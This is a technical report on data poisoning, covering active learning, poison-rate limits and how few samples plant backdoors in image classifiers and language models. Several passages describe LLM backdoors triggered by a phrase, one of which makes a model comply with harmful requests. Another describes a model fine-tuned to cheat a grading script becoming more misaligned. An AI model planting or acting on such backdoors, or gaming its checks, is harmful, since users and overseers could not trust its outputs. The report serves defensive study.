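# Data manipulation during early training and active learning

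## How a model learns from a small or growing dataset, and who can alter the data

Data poisoning is the practice of adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known attack dates from 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers, most of them about image classifiers. In its framework, the victim trains a model from scratch, fine-tunes a downloaded one, or hands the training to a third party, and in each case the dataset exists before training starts. Many systems start with much less data or keep collecting it after training starts, so for them it also matters when the bad data arrive and who can send them.

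### The active learning cycle

A classifier maps an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its predictions match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. Inputs are often free to collect, but labeling them can be very expensive. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the example of speech recordings, where marking the individual sounds takes 400 times as long as the audio, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech.

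Active learning is a response to that cost. A team labels a small seed set, trains a first model on it, and uses that model's predictions to decide which of the remaining examples are worth paying for. Suppose the team has 50,000 unlabelled photographs and enough money to label 5,000. One turn of the cycle then goes like this:

1. The current model makes a prediction for every photograph in the unlabelled pool, and a rule called the acquisition function turns each prediction into a score.
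2. The software takes the highest-scoring batch, say 500 photographs.
3. An annotator (the literature often says "oracle") labels the batch.
4. The batch joins the labelled set, and the model trains again on the enlarged set.

After ten rounds the labelling budget is used up and the process stops. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used these proportions, 1% of the pool per round and 10% overall, in its simulated attack on active learning.

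In symbols, if $U_t$ is the pool at round $t$, $\theta_{t-1}$ the parameters after the previous round and $a$ the acquisition function, the cycle selects

$$x_t^* = \arg\max_{x \in U_t} a(x; \theta_{t-1}).$$

The subscript on $\theta$ matters for security because the model that scores this round's pool was trained on last round's labels. A bad example can therefore damage both the model's parameters and the choice of the next batch.

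*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) sets out the same problem formally. It assumes that the seed set (its "warm-up dataset") and the pool come from the same distribution as the test data and that the annotator always returns a true label, and an attacker needs to break only one of these assumptions.

A model trained on actively chosen labels can be much more accurate than one trained on the same number of random labels. In a toy problem from Settles, with 400 points in two overlapping clusters, a model reached 70% accuracy with 30 randomly chosen labels and 90% with 30 actively chosen ones. The gap was smaller on a real task, sorting newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey, where accuracy after 30 new labels was 73% with random selection and 81% with active selection.

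Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 practitioners in language technology for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*. Sixty-three had used active learning, and they gave details of 33 recent projects with human annotators. Most of these projects selected examples by the model's uncertainty. About 39% stopped when the budget ran out, which does not in itself require anyone to check what the model has learned, while 30% stopped after testing the model on held-out data with trusted labels. The sample probably leans towards people who already like active learning, since the researchers wrote to 601 people who had published papers on it.

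### Training once, and training on whatever arrives

When a model trains once on a fixed dataset, its predictions don't affect the data it learns from. Someone collects and labels the data before training starts, so a defender can at least look through the whole dataset first.

In online learning, the model updates repeatedly as new data arrive, often while it is in use. The labels may come from the users themselves, and Settles gives the examples of spam flags on emails and star ratings on films. A stranger's click may therefore change the model's parameters without any annotator being involved. *WAPP* (2026) studies web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, so it counts that traffic as part of the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach.

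In an intermediate arrangement, which Settles calls stream-based selective sampling, items arrive one at a time, and the system either requests a label for each or discards it. A planted item may only have to score above a fixed threshold to be selected, rather than outscore the rest of the pool as it must in the pool-based cycle.

### Three scores for uncertainty

The common acquisition functions all favour examples where the model's prediction is uncertain, but they measure uncertainty differently. Here, $p(y_k \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $y_k$ given input $x$, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the largest and second-largest of these probabilities.

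- Least confidence is $1 - p_1$. The example with the highest value wins.
- Margin is $p_1 - p_2$. Here the smallest value wins.
- Entropy is $-\sum_k p(y_k \mid x)\log p(y_k \mid x)$, which is largest when the model spreads its probability evenly over all the classes. The highest value wins.

Take two photographs and three classes. For photograph A the model predicts (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), and for photograph B (0.40, 0.30, 0.30).

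| Score | A | B | Selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.10 | A |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.78 | 1.09 | B |

The model gives photograph A nearly equal probabilities for two classes and almost none for the third. Margin compares only the top two probabilities, so it selects A. Entropy uses all three and selects B, whose value of 1.09 is just below the three-class maximum of about 1.10. Least confidence uses only the top probability, which is lower for B, so it also selects B.

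With two classes, all three scores pick the same example, the one whose probability is nearest 0.5. Settles reports that comparisons of the scores with more classes gave mixed results, and that the best choice may depend on the application. Other acquisition functions select varied batches, or examples on which several models disagree. An attacker who wants a planted photograph to reach the annotator benefits from knowing which rule the team uses, because an image balanced between two classes may rank high under margin but much lower under entropy.

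### Two meanings of "early"

Bad data can come early in a single training run. A run consists of many small steps, each of which computes the model's error on a small batch of examples and shifts the parameters to reduce it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, show why the order of the batches matters. If $L_j$ is the error on batch $j$, $\eta$ the step size and $\theta_1$ the starting point, then after $N$ steps the parameters are approximately

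$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j} \nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} \nabla\nabla L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1).$$

Reordering the batches leaves the sum multiplied by $\eta$ unchanged, but it changes the double sum multiplied by $\eta^2$, because that sum pairs each batch with the batches before it. Shumailov and colleagues turned this into an attack that changes only the order of the batches. It cut an image classifier's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, from about 91% to between 78% and 80%. An experimenter can study timing within a run by varying when the poison goes in. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) does this by feeding poisoned batches to different checkpoints (saved intermediate states) of one language model, Pythia.

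Bad data can also enter early, when a system has collected little else. Ten manipulated photographs are a poison count of ten in any dataset, but they make a poison rate of 5% in a seed set of 200 and 0.005% in a dataset of 200,000. A model trained on almost nothing also gives scores that carry little information about which examples to label, which *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes as the cold-start problem. One remedy the paper describes is to have a large language model label or even write the seed set, which is then only as trustworthy as that model.

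The two meanings of "early" do not always coincide. If a team retrains from scratch after every round and shuffles its data, the seed examples appear throughout each run, so poison in the seed set arrives early in the system's life but not specifically early in the run. If the team continues from the previous round's parameters, as Zhi and colleagues did, the seed data come early in both senses. A language model a few hours into training on an enormous corpus is early in its run but has no shortage of data.

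Zhi and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to target the seed set, because poisoning the original training set usually takes insider access and there is little point in attacking a model whose predictions are already unreliable. The point about access is fair for data that a company gathers privately, but much weaker for a team that takes its first examples from a public repository. The point about unreliable predictions depends on the attacker wanting immediate results. An attacker willing to wait would care more about whether the effect survives as clean data accumulate.

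The defender's options depend largely on whether the seed set is clean. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes a favourable case in which the seed set is clean and the poison comes later, through further collection, online learning or an insider. The defender can then test whether adding the new examples lowers accuracy compared with using the clean data alone, which helps against poison that does general damage. In the harder case, the poison may have been there from the start, and the defender has no time stamps or records of origin to identify a clean subset.

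### What poisoning is for

Cinà and colleagues divide poisoning attacks by aim. For example, an attacker might try to make a road-sign classifier unusable by causing errors on signs of every kind. Another might try to make the model read one particular stop sign as a speed limit while handling other signs normally. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small yellow sticker. A model with this backdoor reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reads any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit.

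General damage tends to show up in a routine accuracy test, but a single chosen error or a backdoor may leave the test score almost unchanged. Experiments on backdoors therefore report both accuracy on ordinary inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. A backdoor requires more of the attacker, who has to get the trigger into the training data and later into the input. NIST notes that no other attack in the literature needs control of both.

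*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker changes: the labels, the inputs, or both. Attacks that change only the inputs and leave every label correct are called clean-label attacks. They are the natural threat to active learning, where an outsider may slip a photograph into the pool and an honest annotator then labels it.

Correctly labelled examples can also do harm. In one method, the attacker adds a faint pattern to photographs of the class that the backdoor should produce, such as speed limit signs. The annotator labels the signs correctly, and the model learns to treat the pattern as evidence of a speed limit sign. Another method, feature collision, aims to make the model misclassify one chosen image, such as a particular stop sign. The attacker slightly alters a training image of a speed limit sign until the model's internal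 representation of it nearly matches that of the stop sign. Training then attaches the speed limit label to that region of the representation, which includes the stop sign. NIST considers clean-label backdoors more realistic than those that require false labels, though they typically need more poisoned examples.

Poisoning changes the model itself, whereas evasion deceives a finished model with a crafted input. Miller and colleagues describe both attacks against the same kind of spam filter. A spammer can evade the filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message. The spammer can also poison the filter by sending legitimate-looking mail from a blacklisted address. The filter takes these messages as labelled examples of spam, updates on them, and becomes worse at telling spam from legitimate mail.

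### What an attacker can reach, and what an attacker can know

Few attackers can alter every part of the learning cycle. For each stage, the table lists what an attacker may be able to change and what knowledge would help them.

| Stage | What the attacker may alter | Useful knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed set | Examples, sometimes with their labels | Where the team gets its first data |
| Scoring and selection | Items in the unlabelled pool, before the model scores them | The model's parameters and the acquisition function |
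| Labelling | Labels, through a dishonest annotator or a compromised labelling system | Which items the model selected |
| Retraining | The order of the data, through storage or loading software | The model's error on each example |
| Use after release | User feedback and new inputs | How feedback enters the next update |

A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters, and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and may know, for example, the model's architecture but not its parameters. These definitions vary. For Shumailov and colleagues, a black-box attacker sees only the data on their way to the model, not the model's outputs. Attackers who lack knowledge of the model usually train a substitute, called a surrogate, and use it to design the poison, hoping that the poison will also work on the real target.

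Not knowing the model weakens some attacks more than others. Shumailov and colleagues also built backdoors purely by choosing which clean examples went into each batch, and measured how often the trigger worked on an image classifier. It worked 99% of the time with conventional poisoning, which uses altered images, compared with an average of 91% for their white-box attacker and 68% for their black-box attacker. Results for both of their attackers varied widely between runs.

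Zhi and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the current model before each selection and alter some of the new items before they enter the pool, but can't change the labels or the original training data. An attacker could plausibly alter new items for any team that collects data from outside. Reading the model is harder, unless the team starts from a publicly downloadable one, whose parameters anyone can read. Once the team has retrained that model on its own data, an outsider without access to the new version would have to use a surrogate model.

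## How many manipulated examples it takes

Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance has less effect as clean data are added, just as a fixed number of bad values shifts an average less when there are more good ones. But planting a backdoor can take nearly the same number of poisoned examples in a small dataset as in an enormous one, and in some recent experiments extra clean data even made the backdoor stronger. The poison rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, therefore predicts the effect of some attacks well and others badly.

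### Bad values in an average

Suppose a system estimates an average from $n$ clean values centred on zero, and rejects any value larger than a bound $B$. An attacker adds $m$ values, all equal to $B$. The average then moves from about zero to

$$\frac{mB}{n+m}.$$

If each bad value lies $B$ above the mean of the clean values, five bad values among 50 clean ones raise the overall mean by $5B/55$, or about 9% of $B$. Among 5,000 clean values, the same five raise it by $5B/5005$, or about 0.1% of $B$. To get the 9% shift in the larger dataset, an attacker needs 500 bad values, so for a given $B$ the shift depends only on the poison rate, the fraction of all values that are bad.

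Random error also shrinks as data accumulate, but more slowly. If the clean values have a standard deviation of a third of $B$, an average of 50 of them typically misses the true value by about 4.7% of $B$, and the five bad values shift it by nearly twice that. An average of 5,000 typically misses by about 0.5% of $B$, roughly five times the shift from the same five bad values. The bad values are therefore the main source of error in the small dataset but hardly matter in the large one.

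The bound does a lot of work here. Without it, a single bad value could move either average as far as the attacker liked.

### The same calculation for a trained model

A trained model has many parameters instead of one average, but a similar formula holds when the poison rate is low. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, derive it as follows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poison rate, $\theta_0$ the parameters that clean data alone would produce, and $\theta_\varepsilon$ the parameters after poisoning. Then

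$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the error on the poison minus the gradient of the error on the clean data, both at $\theta_0$. It gives the direction and strength of the poison's pull on the parameters. $H$ is the curvature of the clean error, meaning how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from $\theta_0$.

The average is a special case. When the error is half the squared distance, the curvature is 1 and the gradient difference is $-B$, so the formula gives a shift of $\varepsilon B$. Since $\varepsilon = m/(n+m)$, the shift is $mB/(n+m)$, as above.

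The average doesn't account for curvature. When clean data constrain a parameter tightly, its curvature is high and poison moves it very little. The same poison at the same rate moves a parameter much further if clean data hardly constrain it. A curvature of 0.01, for example, allows a shift 100 times as large as a curvature of 1. A model can therefore resist poison in most respects and still be easy to shift in a few.

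Halder and colleagues also show that this implies the increase in overall error grows with the square of the poison rate, because the clean parameters are at a minimum of the error, where small changes barely raise it. Halving the rate should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. The derivation assumes that the error is smooth and curves upwards in every direction from the minimum. Large neural networks often fail the second condition, and their measured behaviour does differ from this prediction.

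### Limits that hold for any learner

These formulas describe ordinary training, which includes no defense against poisoning. A defender would also want to know how much poisoned data the best possible learner could withstand.

In 1993 the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Ming Li published a limit for what they called malicious noise, where an attacker controls a share of the examples completely, inputs and labels alike. If the user wants an error of at most $\varepsilon$ (here a target error, not a poison rate), no learner can guarantee it once the attacker's share reaches

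$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Two candidate rules are enough for the argument. Suppose they agree on 95% of inputs, and one of them is true. For every 100 honest examples, the attacker adds five from the region where the rules disagree, labelled according to the false rule. The learner then has 95 examples that fit both rules, five that fit only the true one and five that fit only the false one. It can only guess between them, and if it guesses wrong, it will err on 5% of inputs. The attacker has supplied 5 of the 105 examples, a fraction of $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.8%.

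Adding more data at the same poison rate doesn't help, because the two sets of five grow at the same rate. Ten manipulated photographs are just enough to exceed the limit for a target error of 5% in a seed set of 200, while an attacker would need more than 9,500 in a dataset of 200,000.

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that harder tasks tolerate fewer manipulated examples. If even the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a particular prediction right, they propose that no defence can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ manipulated examples in a training set of $N$. Above that number, an attacker could reduce the prediction to chance level.

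If a task needs 100 clean examples, the tolerable number of manipulated examples is on the order of two in a seed set of 200 and 2,000 in a dataset of 200,000. Ten manipulated photographs would therefore be about five times the tolerable number for the small set, but only about 0.5% of it for the large one. These numbers are only a rough guide because the estimates leave out an unknown constant factor.

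Intuitively, anyone who draws $n$ examples at random from such a training set will, on average, draw one bad example. A learner that needs $n$ examples to learn the task therefore can't count on a clean sample. A more data-efficient learner could use a smaller sample, which is more likely to be clean. If a good pretrained model cut the requirement from 100 examples to 10, the number of manipulated examples needed in the seed set would rise from about two to about 20. Wang and colleagues used this link between data efficiency and robustness to strengthen a defence that trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

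Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for a few simple tasks. In one, the examples fall into $k$ perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to match each group to its name. This takes on the order of $k$ clean examples, and an attacker can defeat any learner by changing a share of the training set on the order of $1/k$. In another, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorize each label separately. The same inverse relation holds between the number of clean examples needed and the share an attacker has to change. They also prove the conjecture for classes that form round, bell-shaped clouds of points.

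For other tasks, they offer a more general argument. Suppose two possible worlds require different predictions, and their data distributions differ by $\delta$ (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event). A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell the worlds apart, while an attacker who changes a share $\delta$ of the data can make one world look exactly like the other. This supports the conjecture without proving it, because $1/\delta$ is only a lower bound on the number of clean examples the learner needs.

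The conjecture also assumes a strong attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as insert them, whereas an outsider who uploads photographs can usually only insert them. The dose also applies to only one test input at a time. An attacker who wants general damage has to spoil many predictions with a single set of poison, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this may be impossible when different predictions require different poison. The conjecture may therefore overestimate how much general damage an attacker can do.

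Both limits are rates, and both describe the most that a defence could survive. Standard training may fail at much lower doses.

### Backdoors that need a near-constant count

Large language models would be hard to attack if backdoors also needed a fixed share of the training data. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls about 0.1% of the training text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

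In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs that much. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a given amount of computation well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

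Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To test this, the researchers had the model continue 300 text openings with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so it rises sharply when the text turns to nonsense. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

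The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model on its standard dataset and 0.00016% for the largest model. The poison rate was thus more than 20 times lower for the largest model, with no visible loss of effect.

Model size changes along with dataset size in this comparison. Larger models learn more from each example, which might cancel out the dilution. But the results from models trained on half and double the usual amount of text point to the same conclusion with model size held fixed. So do further runs on the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, in which Souly and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and used a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. The attack's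 success increased with the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, uses datasets closer in size to the small ones this report covers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, plus poisoned examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded. One model trained with 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, and behaved normally on every test request without it.

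The researchers fitted a formula to these results, in which $\beta$ is the poison count and $n$ the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

According to this formula, a 50% success rate requires about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The required count grows very slowly, roughly with $\log\log n$. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the exact form means little outside the range they tested.

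GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, showed the same pattern. For the backdoor that switches to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, made a larger difference than dataset size. In the datasets of 1,000 examples, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

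This is partly good news for a team with little data, since the attacker needs nearly as many examples as against a large dataset and has fewer clean ones to hide them among. Seventeen bad examples are 1.7% of a dataset of 1,000, while twenty are 0.02% of a dataset of 100,000. Someone who reads through the smaller dataset has a fair chance of finding one.

All of these backdoors are simple, and a more complicated behaviour may take more examples. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training can weaken a backdoor, so the number of examples needed to install one may not be enough to make it last.

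### When clean data strengthen the poison

A near-constant count of manipulated examples means that adding clean data does little to protect against a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which clean data help the attacker. The title refers to the claim in homeopathy that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment builds on an earlier finding that a "student" model can pick up a trait from a "teacher" by training on the teacher's output, even when that output has no visible connection with the trait. Both models must start from the same parameters. The researchers told a teacher, the open model Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no words. A student trained on them never answered in German.

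The researchers then added lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean lists included, the student answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and still answered everyone else in English.

Longer training doesn't explain the result. A student that trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps gave no German answers, and even with 20 times as many poisoned lists, at most 4% of answers were in German. When the researchers fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned, German answers rose from 0% with no poisoned examples to 58.7% with 30% poisoned, then fell to 0% when all the examples were poisoned.

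Other experiments did not use a teacher. In one, the poisoned examples gave obsolete 19th-century names for birds, and the researchers measured how often the trained model answered unrelated questions as a 19th-century person would. In another, the poisoned examples were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The researchers measured how often a small image classifier trained with these examples labeled other patched digits (5, 6, 8 and 9) as 7.

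| Behaviour in response to the trigger | Poisoned examples | Rate with poison only | Clean examples added | Rate after adding them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in German | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| Answers like a 19th-century person | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Reads a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

The bird result depends on another language model's judgement of the answers, which Clarke and colleagues found to be lenient. In the digit experiment, patched digits from 0 to 4 almost always came out as 7, with or without clean data, so the poison worked on its own for the kinds of digit that the attacker had mislabelled. The clean data changed how far the trigger's effect spread.

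The researchers also tested a harmful trait by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading script, under an instruction that permitted the cheating, and then asking it unrelated questions. Under that instruction, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests, compared with 4.3% for the model before fine-tuning. When only 20% of the training examples showed cheating and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the share rose to 15.7%. The effect is much smaller than in the table, though the dataset had only 970 examples.

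Poisoning works only under certain conditions. The poisoned examples need a trigger that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried. The clean data also have to resemble the poisoned data. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data gave 0%, and in the digit experiment, adding 9,000 correct images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate from 9.8% to 6.2%. Finally, there have to be enough poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, it took about 500 poisoned ones for Qwen3-8B to learn the trait.

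Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so the student could link German to either. Training favours the link that requires the smallest change to the parameters. Because the task is a much larger part of the input than the name, the student links German to number lists, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. Adding clean lists without German rules out that link, so the student links German to the name instead.

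In the regression model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison perfectly. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists a new link to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone transmit 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

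The model is a simplification and can't explain, for instance, why Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. The experiments cover only two small language models and one tiny image classifier, and the researchers built the poison to suit the effect. They also list earlier cases in which clean data weakened the poison. Rando and Tramèr, for example, found that poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data used to train a chatbot did not produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request.

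Even so, the result matters for a dataset that grows. A team might train a model on a suspicious batch alone, see nothing wrong and accept it. The backdoor could then appear after thousands of ordinary examples of the same kind are added. Clarke and colleagues trained on each mixture all at once, so they have not shown this sequence directly, but testing a batch in isolation looks like a weak check.

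### General damage depends on the rate

Halder and colleagues measured a different outcome, how much poison degrades a language model on ordinary text. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters at various poison rates, each paired with a clean model that had the same design and training schedule. They then compared perplexity on clean text. If $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity, the results roughly followed a power law:

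$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ determines how much a lower poison rate reduces the damage. If the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the damage falls by a factor of 100 with an exponent of 2, as the smooth formula predicts. With an exponent of 1 it falls by a factor of 10, and with 0.5 by a factor of only about 3.

The measured exponent was usually not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training progress. Early in training it was near 1 in both smaller and larger models. It then rose in larger models and drifted towards 0 in smaller ones. An exponent near 0 means the damage hardly depends on the rate. By the end of the training schedule the exponent was higher for larger models, so their damage fell faster as the rate fell. A single figure for "the harm done by 1% poison" would therefore be misleading, even within one family of models.

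To find out where such exponents could come from, Halder and colleagues built a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has many independent parameters, each training example carries information about just one of them, and a few rare examples are very informative. The defender caps the influence of every example, much like the bound $B$ on the average. A higher cap preserves more of the information in the rare clean examples, but it also gives each poisoned example more influence.

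Suppose each parameter gets two examples on average and 1% of examples are poisoned. About 2% of parameters then get a poisoned example, and their one or two clean examples can't outweigh it. Halving the poison rate halves the number of affected parameters but leaves each of them just as wrong. If there are 1,000 examples per parameter, each parameter gets about 10 poisoned examples and 990 clean ones, so it moves only slightly. Halving the poison rate then halves how far each parameter moves, which cuts the squared error to a quarter.

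The exponent differs between scarce and plentiful data, even when the defender chooses the best cap. For one typical rarity of informative examples, it is 0.5 when data are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage by a factor of 10 in the scarce case and 100 in the plentiful one. Scarcity makes the model more fragile in most settings, but less fragile when extreme examples are common enough.

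Halder and colleagues extend this toy model to real language models using assumptions they present as hypotheses. But the mechanism suggests judging "little data" by the number of clean examples that bear on each parameter, because those examples protect it. A seed set of 200 photographs has few clean examples for almost every parameter, while a huge dataset may have few only for parameters that depend on unusual inputs.

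### Why both results can be true

A rare trigger is one of those unusual cases. In the earlier example of an average over five bad values and 5,000 clean ones, imagine that all the bad values and none of the clean ones contain an unusual phrase. The overall average moves by 0.1% of $B$, but the average over values with the phrase moves by the full $B$, because $n$ is zero for that group. A model flexible enough to treat the phrase separately can learn both averages at once, and adding another million clean values without the phrase would not change the average for values with it.

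Clean text without the trigger gives almost no curvature in the direction that links the trigger to the bad behaviour, so dividing a tiny poison rate by that curvature can still give a large parameter shift. Clarke and colleagues' regression model has the same feature. With unlimited clean data that match the poison, the transmitted share approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the poison count. The model also explains why one example isn't enough, since a few examples can't overcome training's resistance to new associations.

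The two sets of experiments used very similar poison. Halder and colleagues inserted an unusual character, repeated ten times, followed by random text or French, and Souly and colleagues inserted a trigger followed by random tokens. But Halder and colleagues measured the effect on text without the trigger, where clean examples are plentiful, while Souly and colleagues measured it on text with the trigger, where there are almost none. The same batch of documents could therefore install a working backdoor while barely affecting general quality. If general damage were proportional to the poison rate (an exponent of 1), going from a rate of 1% to the 0.00016% that sufficed for the largest backdoored model would cut that damage by a factor of more than 6,000.

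This explanation fits the evidence, but it is an inference from separate studies. If it is right, the rate should matter again when the trigger is common in clean data. An ordinary word that appears in thousands of harmless documents should be a much less effective trigger than the made-up Latin phrase that Souly and colleagues used for fine-tuning. An experiment could test this directly by varying how often the trigger appears in clean examples.

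The lethal dose is also compatible with these results, because it is an upper limit on how much manipulation the best defence could tolerate, and the backdoored language models had no special defence.

### Some targets are much easier than others

The number of poisoned examples needed can also vary widely between inputs in the same task. Wang and colleagues therefore defined their dose separately for each test input. A handwritten 1 takes fewer examples to learn than an 8, so it should also take more poisoned examples to make the model misclassify it.

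Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how large the differences are for attacks on one chosen image. The attacker could make faint changes to 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs but could not change their labels. The attack they used most, gradient matching, designs the changes so that training on the altered photographs moves the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with the wrong label would.

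In one experiment, researchers tried to make models misclassify each of 100 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The average success rate was about 79%, but an average over random targets describes few of them well. Of the 900 combinations of photograph and class, 59% succeeded in every run, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs.

How hard an image is to attack can be partly predicted without attacking it. Xu and colleagues trained clean models from 100 different starting points and recorded how often, across all training stages, the models classified each test image correctly. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the images of planes that the models classified correctly most often, compared with 94% on those they classified correctly least often. Some of this gap may be trivial, because a clean model already predicted the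 attacker's intended class for 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and class that the researchers examined. They removed those combinations from a later comparison between classes.

The model's final confidence in an image did not reliably predict whether the attack would succeed. In one test, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on images with a final confidence of over 99.9% but a less steady history, compared with 47% on images with slightly lower confidence and a near-perfect history.

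The poison count matters most for the hard targets. With dogs as the targets, the success rates were:

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Steadily recognized dogs | Least steadily recognized dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 500 | 96% | 99% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26% | 66% |

With 50 manipulated images, an attacker who can choose the target has a large advantage over one who needs a particular image. That advantage disappears at 500, when nearly every dog image is vulnerable.

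The attack's success also depends on which class the attacker wants the model to output. For bird images, average success ranged from 60% for the hardest class to 84% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues tried to predict this difficulty from a clean model by finding the smallest single step along the gradient that would make it give the wrong answer. For ships, the hardest class required a larger step than the easiest (0.119 versus 0.085), as expected. For horses the order was reversed, so the measure is a rough guide at best.

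These experiments assume an attacker who knows the clean training data, the model's design and the training method. They also leave out backdoors, whose difficulty depends more on the trigger than on the image.

Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical attack that applies when the attacker would sometimes succeed without manipulating the data. The attack needs to replace only on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ of the $N$ training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 14 out of 200 or about 450 out of 200,000. A model trained on a small seed set makes many uncertain predictions, so an attacker who can choose which one to target should have many options.

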